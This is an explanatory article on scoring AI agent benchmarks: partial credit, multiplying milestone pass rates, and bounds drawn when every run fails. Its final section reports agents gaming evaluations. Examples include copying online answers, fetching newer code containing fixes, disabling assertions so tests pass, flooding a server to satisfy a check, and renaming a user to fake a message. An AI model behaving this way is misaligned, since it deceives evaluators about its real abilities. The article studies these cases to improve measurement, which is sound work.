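The looser formulas can also give a poor product a respectable score, because many small passes add up even when the remaining failures ruin the result. For one slide deck, Comet scored 0.54 on checkpoint fractions and 0.59 on single steps, but the layout was so messy that the benchmark's developers called the deck practically unusable. Its whole-checkpoint score of 0.14 better matched their judgment.

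### Credit for doing nothing

In MacAgentBench, each task has 4.1 checkpoints on average, all weighted equally within the task. GPT-5.4 with screen and mouse completed 48.6% of the multi-application tasks, but its partial-credit score was 64.1%. Since a completed task earns full marks, the extra 15.5 points must come from the 51.4% of runs that failed. Those runs must have passed about 30% of their checkpoints on average.

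Some partial credit may require no work at all. Two versions of the model InternVL3.5 could not write commands in the format OpenClaw needs, so every run ended after a single step. They completed no tasks but still scored 4.9%. Fu and colleagues explain that some checkpoints verify that the agent did not damage what was already there, for instance by altering files it should have left alone. An agent that never acts passes these checkpoints automatically.

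A floor of 4.9% makes little difference to an agent that scores 64%, but it matters for weak ones. The smaller InternVL3.5 model did act when given only the screen and mouse. It took an average of 32 steps per task, completed no tasks and scored 5.4%, half a point more than it got for doing nothing. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another small model, scored 8.9%. The floor is equivalent to more than half of each score, so these figures are weak evidence of early ability.

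A benchmark should check for damage, because an agent that finishes the job and wrecks other files has done harm. But awarding points for passing these checks causes problems. A designer could instead subtract points for damage, or let it cancel the whole score, as RealMobile does with its veto conditions.

As a compromise, Poeltl and colleagues multiply the base weight of nine spreadsheet criteria by 0.35. These nine can largely be met by keeping what the supplied workbook already contains, such as a clearly labelled sheet of assumptions. One of them requires the assumptions to be in one place, and its share of the final score falls from 2.31% to 1.03%. That is 45% of its old value rather than 35%, because each criterion's weight is divided by the sum of the weights in its category, which the discount also reduces.

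An otherwise sensible set of milestones can also award points for doing nothing. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives each sub-task a "criticality weight". In a task to fix a program that sends far too many database queries, identifying the cause earns 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. If an untouched database counts as intact, an agent that finds the cause and then stops would score 0.45, including 0.20 for leaving the data alone. Evaluators can measure the points awarded for doing nothing by running a null agent, a program that does no useful work.

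### Putting the weight on the hard part

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the first version of their benchmark of command-line tasks, use a slightly more general formula:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, so a sub-task can earn partial credit, for example for reproducing a published figure approximately. Because the score is divided by the total weight, only the ratios between weights matter. The weights are equal by default, but designers give the final goal more weight when they think it necessary.

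They also give little weight to the public checks, which the agent can see and which cover file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and cropped images. Suppose a task has three public checks and one hidden test. An agent that writes code only for the visible examples would score 0.75 if all four milestones had equal weight, but 0.30 if each public check were worth 0.1 and the hidden test 0.7.

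Weights can also affect whether a task counts as finished. In this benchmark, an agent passes a task if R is at least 0.95, so a run can fail a check and still pass if that check carries no more than 5% of the weight. The strongest model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 of the 46 tasks at that threshold and nine when Li and colleagues required a perfect score.

They argue that partial credit is necessary to rank models on tasks this hard. Ten of their 17 models had no perfect runs, so a strict pass rate leaves those ten tied. The average partial score separates them, but their order then depends on the weights. The partial score also ranks the models differently from the pass rate. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.74. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks at the 0.95 threshold and averaged 0.25, while GPT-5.4 passed one and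 averaged 0.27. A modest change in the weights might well put Kimi ahead.

### How much do real rankings move?

Several teams have recalculated their scores with different weights, and their rankings mostly stayed the same. The most thorough test is in *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 97 simulated industrial quality-improvement projects. At certain points in a project, the agent must check whether the data are fit for the next analysis, and stop or change course if they are not.

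The reward starts with the harmonic mean of four components: whether the agent ran the required analyses, whether it avoided unnecessary ones, whether its numbers were right, and whether it took the correct route at the decision points. A low value on any one component sharply lowers this mean. The formula then applies penalties for misusing statistical methods and for opening withheld data.

The team recalculated every reward under 11 other formulas, including a plain average, the lowest of the four components, double weight for the route, and harsher or milder penalties. Ten of the 11 produced rankings that had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.98 with the original, kept the same top three, and moved no model more than two places. The other formula, which counted only the route, had a correlation of 0.90. It moved some models three places and dropped one from the top three, but the leader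 stayed the same.

Smaller tests gave similar results. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, combines three levels of measurement with weights of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. Across all sessions, the models ranked in the same order under four sets of weights, including one that counted only the third level. When sessions that could not be measured properly were excluded, counting only the third level moved one model from third to second. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which studies written criteria for judging answers, kept the criteria and individual judgements fixed and found that more elaborate ways of combining them brought no consistent improvement.

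This is good evidence that rankings can survive a change of formula, but weaker evidence that they can survive a change of milestones, because all these tests kept the same components and varied only how to add them up. If the components hardly differ between models, or rise and fall together, reweighting them can't change the rankings much. In DMAIC-Bench, every model ran at least 92% of the required analyses, and the misuse penalty averaged only 0.023. All 11 formulas used the same decision points and the same definition of a wrong turn.

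In the same study, the automatic scorer marks a decision as wrong if the agent runs an analysis that the data do not support, even if the final report disregards the result. Human experts who reviewed a sample of runs in effect changed this pass condition, because they judged what the reports concluded or recommended rather than which analyses the agent ran.

| What the agent should have done | Correct by the scorer | Correct by the experts |
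|---|---|---|
| Stop or change course | 17% | 50% |
| Continue | 90% | 75% |

The first row covers 40 decisions, weighted to represent all such decisions, and the second covers 20. The apparent gap between continuing correctly and stopping correctly shrank from 73 percentage points to 25. At most seven of the 40 decisions come from any one model, so the sample is too small to tell whether the change would also affect how the models rank.

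### Which comparisons hold up

A ranking is most trustworthy when one agent does at least as well as the other at every depth or on every kind of check, because no reweighting of those checks can then reverse it. It is also fairly safe when the agents fail in similar ways, as the six medical chatbots did, because a new set of milestones then moves all their scores together. Comparisons are risky when the agents fail in different ways, for example when one always gets halfway and the other either finishes or fails early. A small gap between such agents means very little unless it persists under several plausible ways of dividing the task into milestones.

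Absolute scores are much less stable, because they depend on how hard the chosen checks are. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on repairing computer infrastructure. The agents passed 91.5% of checks that the repair worked, 80.9% of checks that it lasted (for example, through a restart) and 38.9% of checks that the agent had cleaned up afterwards. These rates come from overlapping but different sets of tasks, so combining them can only illustrate the point. Weighting the three kinds of check equally would give a score of about 70%, while giving 80% of the weight to whether the repair worked and 10% to each of the others would give about 85%.

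InfraBench weights its checks by difficulty. Gao and colleagues set the weights from the results of the agents they tested, then froze them so that future agents will be scored the same way. Testing a different group of agents would probably have produced different weights.

Partial scores are comparable only if they use the same tasks, milestones, weights and pass conditions. For example, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 earned a lower partial score than Comet earned for single steps on KNOWS, but it fully completed about a fifth of its tasks, compared with 2.7% for Comet.

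## How does it change an estimate of the chance of finishing the whole task?

A badly chosen milestone distorts the estimate more when it is the product of the milestones' pass rates. Skipping a milestone loses an agent only a fixed share of the points in a partial-credit score, but in a product estimate, a successful run that skips one doesn't count at all. Adding milestones makes the estimate steadier but usually too low. If an agent fails at every milestone, adding more can also make the agent look very safe on little evidence.

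### When the product is right

Each pass rate is conditional on the agent having passed the earlier milestones, so multiplying the rates doesn't assume that the milestones are independent. But two conditions must hold for the product to be an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over many repetitions.

One condition for multiplying milestone pass rates is that every successful run passes every milestone in order. Suppose an agent attempting the sales task finds the March file in 90% of runs. In 40% of those runs, it saves the four figures to a working file, then computes the total correctly 90% of the time and sends it correctly 90% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.29. In the other 60% of runs that find the file, the agent adds up the figures without saving them and emails the right total 60% of the time. This adds 0.9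 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.32, so the real success rate is about 0.62, more than twice the estimate.

The other condition is that each sub-task starts from the states the agent would reach, in the same proportions. Suppose half of the agent's working files are tidy and lead to a correct total 95% of the time, while the other half are cluttered with February figures and lead to one 55% of the time. The right pass rate is 75%, but an evaluator who always supplies a tidy file will measure 95%. The measured rate can also be too low, because an agent that extracted the figures itself may remember something useful that the prepared folder doesn't contain.

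Small errors in the measured pass rates compound when the rates are multiplied. If an agent actually passes each of eight milestones 99% of the time, it finishes 92% of its runs. If the prepared states lower each measured pass rate to 95%, multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 66%.

### What splitting buys

The method gives a more precise estimate than running the whole task. If an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 1/20 of the time, it finishes 1 run in 400. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, which gives an estimate of zero. A single success would give an estimate of 1%, which is four times too high.

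With 100 runs at each milestone instead, the evaluator can expect about five passes at each, and the chance of getting no passes at one or both milestones is about 1%. The variance of the estimate is about 9.5 times smaller. The total work is about the same, since each of the 200 runs covers only part of the task.

Splitting the task reduces the error because each milestone has a higher pass rate than the whole task. When an evaluator measures a pass rate q in N runs, the expected squared relative error is (1/q − 1)/N, and these errors roughly add up when the rates are multiplied. Here, 1/q − 1 is 399 for the whole task and 19 for each of the two milestones, or 38 together. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) uses this relation to show that splitting a task never increases the variance, as long as the method's assumptions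 hold and each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would have had.

The gain shrinks as the number of milestones grows. This table is for a true success rate of 1/400, equally hard milestones and 100 runs at each:

| Milestones | Typical error, as a share of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the whole task) | 200% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 16 | 27% |

Going from eight milestones to sixteen hardly improves the estimate, and each added milestone is another step that a successful run might skip. On these figures, there is little statistical reason to divide a task very finely.

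### How DeepMind used it

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the product as a fallback. They first ran the complete task several times and, if any run succeeded, reported the share that did. They turned to milestones only if every run failed, starting each sub-task from a human-written solution. If the agent never passed some milestone, a human expert helped it choose its actions, and the researchers factored the amount of help into the estimate.

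As a last resort, they calculated how likely the model was to produce the actions in a human-written solution. That solution is only one of many, so the result is a lower bound on the model's success rate and may be far below it.

This order makes practical sense, but it means evaluators use the product estimate when they have no successes to check it against. Testing whether the method works requires tasks that agents do finish.

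### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues did this with ten short tasks that involve running code and solving logic and maths problems. They picked tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which should suit the method. They had GPT-4o attempt six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempt the other four, so that success rates would vary widely.

The agent did 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. It had to submit an answer at every milestone. Each later sub-task started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, so the agent built on its own work rather than a person's.

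The team graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order, while the other rule counted only the final answer. All figures are percentages except the number of milestones, and "upper limit" is the top of the estimate's 97.5% interval.

| Task | Milestones | Product estimate | Upper limit | Success, strict grading | Success, final answer only |
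|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Debug a program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
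| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

Under strict grading, the estimates fit well, and only the first task's success rate falls outside its interval. When only the final answer counts, the estimates are too low on every task, and seven of the ten success rates lie above their intervals.

The count of seven slightly overstates the problem. The marathon and Collatz tasks miss by less than two percentage points, and a success rate measured in 100 runs can easily be off by four. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large gaps. In the scavenger hunt, where the agent opens a series of files and solves a puzzle in each to find the next, 79 runs reached the right answer but only 46 met the strict rule. The other 33 did not record a correct answer at every milestone in order.

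### Why the estimate comes out low

The team identified several ways in which a successful run can fail to match the milestones:

- *A different order.* One of DeepMind's tasks has the agent sign up for an online service before installing some web software, although it could do either first.
- *A skipped step.* One intermediate question had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess correctly one time in 12.
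- *An unforeseen method.* One maths problem's milestone expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.
- *Unrecorded progress.* Sometimes the agent did the work but forgot to submit it or submitted it in the wrong format.

All four lower the estimate, which is more dangerous than raising it when the task is one that nobody wants the agent to be able to do. Unearned passes raise the estimate, so the two kinds of error can partly cancel out, but an evaluator can't count on that.

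Højmark and colleagues expected the underestimate to grow as tasks become more complicated, because complicated tasks have more possible solutions. A more recent benchmark, *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), fits that expectation. It has 57 tasks in which an agent writes software that turns raw scientific measurements into an image, such as a medical scan. It tests models separately on planning the software, writing its individual parts, and completing the whole task.

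Claude Opus 4.6 produced an acceptable plan for 29 of the 57 tasks. For seven of those it also got every part of the program right, and it completed five of the seven. Treating the plan and the parts as compulsory milestones gives an estimated completion rate of 29/57 × 7/29 × 5/7 = 5/57, or 9%. But the model completed 17 tasks, or 30%, including 12 where it had failed at least one of the earlier tests.

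One of those 12 involved making a film of a black hole. Claude's plan left out the recommended model of how the image moves between frames, but the test images changed so slowly that a cruder method was good enough. In other cases, error messages from the running program helped the model fix its mistakes.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The tests of individual parts required close numerical agreement with a reference solution, which a working program doesn't always need. The three tests also used separate runs, so a bad plan in one doesn't prove that the model followed a bad plan in another.

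The method suits a few tasks much better, such as DeepMind's task of setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and it is hard to think of another order.

The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, comes even closer to the ideal. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), every agent follows the same fixed strategy, so the researchers know the correct position before and after each move. They can estimate the success rate per move from a random sample of moves, and they report that the error rate stayed stable as they added disks. The estimate still has to be extremely accurate. If mistakes aren't corrected, a success rate of 99.9999% per move gives only a 37% chance of a million perfect moves.

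### What the next sub-task starts from

For the first task in the table, the estimate depended heavily on the starting state. Only seven of GPT-3.5's 100 runs passed the first milestone, and those seven solutions were poor. When the second sub-task continued from them, the product was 0.1%. When the team repeated the second sub-task from a good solution written by a person, the product rose to 4.3%. The success rate under strict grading was 1%, so the first estimate was ten times too low and the second was about four times too high.

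That 1% comes from one success in 100 runs, so the size of both errors is very uncertain. Continuing from the agent's own runs is still better in principle, because it gives the right answer on average. But with only seven runs to continue from, the estimate depends heavily on their particular flaws. Human-written starts avoid this noise but introduce a bias that more runs won't remove.

Newer agents are also affected by the earlier work they start from. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 states left by agents that had declared a programming or computer task finished although hidden tests still failed. Five other agents then attempted the same tasks, either from the original start or from one of these states. The instructions and tests were identical, and nobody told the agents that the earlier work was faulty.

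On the tasks that involve editing existing software, the typical inherited state already passed 98.4% of the tests, but starting from inherited states lowered success rates by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 72.2% of the tasks from the original start and 20.0% from the inherited states. In one case it inspected the inherited work and submitted it without changing any files, although it could pass all 11 failing tests from the original start.

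The size of the drop also varied between agents. GLM-5.3-Flash was 17.8 points ahead of Qwen-3.8-Flash from the original start, but 15.2 points behind it from the inherited states. Evaluators who prepare different starting states could therefore rank the same agents differently.

Li, Liu and colleagues selected states that had failed. A milestone evaluation starts from states that are supposed to be correct, so the effect would probably be smaller there. But a milestone's verifier can miss a defect, just as the earlier agents' own checks did. In a real run, the agent would carry that defect into the next sub-task. Starting from a clean, human-written state removes the defect, so the measured pass rate is too high.

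### When the agent never passes a milestone

DeepMind uses a method called expert best-of-N for milestones that the agent never passes. At each step the model proposes N actions, and the evaluators sort them by how likely the model was to produce them. An expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the evaluators divide the estimated success rate by i(i + 1), which is 2 for the first action, 6 for the second and 12 for the third.

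Even a step the agent is almost certain to get right therefore halves the estimate. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to the end of a task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Ten such steps would barely change the real success rate but would divide the estimate by at least 1,024.

This happened in their simplest task, where the agent submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%, about what you get by halving 100% eight times. For the freon task, the estimate was 0.2% and the actual success rate was 91%. They argue that no formula could convert this score into a reliable success rate, because an easy task with many trivial steps can get the same score as a hard task with few steps.

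Importance sampling, the statistical theory behind such corrections, would weight each step by the probability that the agent would take the chosen action alone, divided by the probability that it would take it with the expert's help. That weight should be close to 1 for a step that nearly always goes right, but DeepMind's formula never gives a weight above 1/2.

Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from the statistics of rare events. One such method, adaptive multilevel splitting, keeps the runs that have got furthest, copies them and continues from there. It sets the intermediate levels based on the runs, so nobody has to list milestones in advance, but someone still has to define how to measure progress.

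*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a version of this approach to rare behaviours of language models and reports fewer estimates of zero. It also presents a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. This suits safety work, where underestimates are often more harmful.

### When every run fails

The number of milestones has its largest effect when the agent passes none of them. DeepMind's calculation uses a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After n failures in n runs, the 97.5% upper bound on the pass rate is

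1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

If an agent fails all ten runs of an undivided task, the upper bound on its chance of finishing the task is about 28.5%. If it fails all forty of forty runs, the bound is about 8.6%. DeepMind divided one task, implementing a research paper, into four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, two early Gemini models failed all ten of their unaided runs at every milestone, and the published upper bound on finishing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700, or 0.037%. That is more than 200 times lower than the bound from forty failures on the undivided task.

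The average estimate shows the same effect. With a uniform prior, n failures leave an average pass rate of 1/(n + 2), so an evaluator can spread forty failures in several ways:

| Forty failures | Average estimate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 40 on the undivided task | 1 in 42 |
| 20 at each of 2 milestones | 1 in 484 |
| 10 at each of 4 milestones | 1 in 20,736 |
| 5 at each of 8 milestones | 1 in 5.8 million |

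Part of the change comes from the prior alone. Before any run, a uniform prior on the success rate of an undivided task has a mean of 1/2. If the task is split into four milestones, each with its own uniform prior, multiplying them gives a mean of 1/16 for the whole task. With eight milestones, the mean is 1/256. An evaluator who lists more milestones therefore starts by assuming that the task is harder.

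The rest comes from the assumption that the agent has to overcome each obstacle separately. If it does, failing at four is stronger evidence than failing at one, but the failures could share a single cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, in which every attempt succeeds if some hidden factor is favourable, which happens with probability r, and otherwise fails. Each milestone tested separately has a pass rate of r, so the product is r². But the agent passes both whenever the factor is favourable, so the real success rate is r. If r is 10%, the product gives 1% when the real rate is 10%.

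In the sales task, the hidden factor might be whether the agent can work out the company's odd spreadsheet format. An agent that can't will fail the finding, extracting and computing steps, while one that can may pass all three.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a result from software reliability that testing the parts gives no stronger bound than testing the whole if successes at the milestones can depend on each other in any way. In the worst case, all four milestones have the same pass rate as the whole task. Forty failures then rule out a success rate above about 9%, as forty failures on the whole task would. The difference between 9% and 0.037% comes mainly from assuming that the milestones are separate obstacles, not from the agent's test results. The 9% figure still assumes that the agent cannot finish the task without passing every milestone.

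### Many attempts instead of one

Someone may let an agent try repeatedly, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, it could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. They use the record of forty failures and a confidence level of 97.5%. The answer depends on what happens after a failure.

The forty failures support a limit of 169 attempts if a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

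If all four milestones have the same pass rate, the highest rate that still leaves a 2.5% chance of forty failures is 8.8%. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four passes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts, such a streak can end in B − 3 places, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This bound stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A tighter, computer-assisted calculation raises that to 185 attempts, the highest limit possible with this method.

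When the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four passes in total, in any of its attempts. With a pass rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four passes is just under 1% in ten attempts and just over 1% in eleven. The risk also grows faster than when the agent doesn't keep its progress. As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts multiplies it by up to 16, instead of roughly doubling it.

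The number of milestones changes both limits. Here are the results for ten failures at each milestone:

| Milestones | Failures in total | Attempts allowed if failure erases progress | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 169 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 222,455 | 31 |

Going from three milestones to six, which doubles the number of failures, raises the limit from 8 to over 220,000 if failure erases progress, and from 4 to 31 if progress is kept. So an evaluator who wants to make a very strong safety claim has to show that the milestones are real and that a failure wipes out the earlier work. Earlier work often survives a failure. An agent that has stolen a password still has it after a later step goes wrong, and files it has written stay on the disk unless someone deletes them. Some tasks save progress only at certain points, so they fall between the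 two cases.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the conditions openly:

- The agent cannot skip a milestone or finish by another route, and a failure erases exactly as much progress as the model assumes.
- Every try at a milestone uses up one attempt.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than its pass rate from the prepared state.

The third condition is the hardest to defend. A hidden factor that affects both milestones violates it, because passing the first is evidence that the factor is favourable and that the next pass is more likely. An agent that learns from its error messages also violates it. Holding on average isn't enough, and runs from prepared states alone cannot check the condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their figures as a conditional calculation, not as a finding about the Gemini models.

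### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters have long argued about this kind of calculation. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%.

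The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to explain a criticism by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the approach "a doomed methodology". Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three main objections. People forget to imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, or don't adjust their beliefs enough when they try. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing more stages.

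Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's post about cryonics, the freezing of people for possible revival, as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that the estimates in that post were conditional on the earlier stages and that there was only one plausible route to revival. Kaufman also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and that this gives better results than guessing the overall share directly.

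Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid whenever every stage is necessary. Silver's mistake, if he made one, was in the probabilities he used. The business example works partly because companies have data on each step from customers who got that far. An estimate made by multiplying probabilities needs data from starting states like these, which a prepared state only approximates.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes a middle position. He multiplies six conditional probabilities, from 65% for the first premise to 95% for the last, and gets about a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He accepts all three objections as real dangers and treats the result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. To check whether the number of premises had distorted the answer, he tried a version with three. It also gave about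 5%, but this is weak evidence because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent.

Carlsmith adds that using very few premises is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to go right. Similarly, someone who guesses directly that an agent has a 10% chance of completing a month-long project may not have thought about everything the project requires.

Two of Yudkowsky's objections apply directly to milestone evaluations. Alternative routes make the product too low, as they did in the scavenger hunt, and a pass rate from a prepared state may not reflect what an earlier success shows about the agent. Evaluators mostly avoid the third objection because they measure pass rates instead of guessing them. But when every run fails, the uniform prior makes that objection apply again. After ten failures in ten runs, the average estimate of a milestone's pass rate is still 1 in 12, so each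 such milestone divides the average estimate for the whole task by another 12.

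## How can an agent pass a milestone without doing the work?

An agent can guess the answer to a milestone, find it somewhere, satisfy the verifier's check by other means, or persuade a grading model to pass it. Dividing a task into milestones also creates shortcuts that the undivided task doesn't have. Passes gained in these ways raise both partial-credit scores and product estimates.

An unearned pass is one that the verifier awards although the agent didn't do the intended work, whether or not the agent tried to exploit anything. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) also counts passes in which the verifier accepted wrong or incomplete work.

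### Five mechanisms

Each mechanism could occur in the sales task:

| Mechanism | Example in the sales task | What the next sub-task inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The agent opens one of the three files at random, and it happens to be the right one | The right file |
| Finding the answer | The agent copies 160,000 from an old email | The right total |
| Causing the checked effect another way | The agent opens all three files, so its log shows that it opened the right one | Three files and no decision about which to use |
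| Producing the artefact without the process | The agent saves four invented figures, and the verifier only counts them | Four wrong figures |
| Influencing a model that grades | The agent writes that it has checked every figure, and the grader accepts the claim | Whatever the agent actually produced |

The last column matters for a product estimate. An agent can still finish the task after a lucky guess or a copied total, but after inventing the figures it must go back and do the work to finish.

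*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) uses a simpler division, between solution contamination and grader gaming. It was published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score well without doing what the task was meant to require. Guessing doesn't fit either category well, because the agent gets no extra information and the grader works as designed.

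CAISI calls both of these cheating, but the word doesn't imply that the model broke a rule or knew it was doing something wrong. The *Background* to the same study, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement. A score raised by a loophole is a worse guide to real work, whether or not the model knew it was exploiting one.

### Guessing and finding answers

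Guessing can raise an agent's score when a question has few possible answers, such as the 12 for one question in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. Suppose an agent can do the work with probability q and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its measured pass rate is then q + (1 − q)/12. An agent with no ability scores 8.3%, one with a true rate of 10% scores 17.5%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 90.8%. Guessing therefore inflates the scores of weak agents most, and those are the agents that evaluators most need milestones to measure.

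The same researchers noticed that models sometimes gave the correct output of a long program without running it. This is harder to classify, because a model that predicts the output may have understood the program.

Guessing fails when there are too many possible answers. CAISI looked for guessing in Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges that each end with the agent submitting a secret string. All 14 models tried to guess the string on at least one challenge, some of them in most of their attempts, and none succeeded. Splitting such a challenge into milestones can make guessing much easier. If one milestone is to identify which of a server's ten services has the flaw, an agent that picks at random will pass it a tenth of the time.

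An agent can look for an existing answer instead of working it out. The challenges in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, come from past competitions, and contestants often publish their solutions. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded walk-throughs, searched them for text in the format of the secret string it had to submit, and submitted what it found. Agents also found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

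Something similar happened on SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix real bugs from open-source software. The maintainers fixed these bugs long ago, so newer versions of the code contain the answers. CAISI had given the agents internet access so they could install the programs they needed. In two runs, OpenAI's o3 used that access to read the newer code, and in one it wrote that it was fetching the fix for "a lesson".

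An agent can find an answer during the test, or the model may have already seen it in its training data. Keeping the agent offline prevents most cases of the first but none of the second. NIST also cites an experiment by the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

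Published solutions are a bigger problem when the milestones come from them, as in the benchmark by Al-Kaswan and colleagues. An agent that finds the walk-through an evaluator used has the final answer and probably most of the intermediate ones, so its partial-credit score can be as misleading as its success rate.

### Satisfying the check another way

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a known security flaw. The agent must cause a particular effect on a target server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding, and a program repeatedly checks for that effect. In one task, the agent was supposed to use the flaw to send the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, so the program passed the run.

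The check correctly detected that the server was down, but it failed as a test of the skill. A server can go down for many reasons, and some are much easier to cause than the one the designers intended. Any milestone checked only by its effect has this weakness.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) describe an older case in *TheAgentCompany*, the office benchmark that Milsom extended. An agent had to ask a particular colleague a question on the company's chat system. It couldn't find the right person, so it renamed another user to match. The paper lists this among the agents' surprising failures, under the heading of self-deception. The agent would have passed a verifier that checked only the recipient's name, but not one that checked the colleague's fixed account number.

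The reward for one false pass also depends on the scoring formula. In TheAgentCompany, half the score is the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it passes every checkpoint. An agent that has honestly passed three of four equal checkpoints scores 0.375. If it passes the fourth by a trick, its score rises to 1. The bonus is meant to encourage agents to finish, but it also makes a shortcut at the last missing checkpoint add five times as much to the score as one that leaves the task incomplete.

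In both of these cases the effect was real, since the server was down and there was a user with the right name. Sometimes an agent's code passes the tests without properly fixing the problem. CAISI describes a SWE-bench task about a program with an assertion, a built-in check that stopped the program when certain entries overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed. CAISI found five tasks that o4-mini passed by removing checks or adding special code for the test cases, which would be unlikely to work as a real fix.

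*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) calls such products "hollow implementations". Its instructions to a model that audits runs classify them as serious exploits, along with copying leaked answers, tampering with protected tests and faking the measurements that the verifier reads.

There is less evidence that agents influence the models that grade them, and none of the cases that CAISI published involves such a grader. But an agent could do so, because it writes much of the text that the model grades. Luo and colleagues note that model graders are inconsistent and tend to give unearned credit, and they count deliberate misrepresentation of work as a form of exploitation.

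The failed sales-analysis run that satisfied Qin and colleagues' whole checklist shows how an agent could pass milestones without doing the work, even without intending to. An agent that wanted to mislead the grader would only need to write a similar log. In TheAgentCompany, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both plays the simulated colleagues and grades work that a simple program can't score. If it accepts an agent's claims too readily, that weakness could affect both the conversation and the grade.

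### What CAISI counted

CAISI used a language model to search old evaluation logs for cheating, and people then confirmed each successful case:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walk-through online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
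| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
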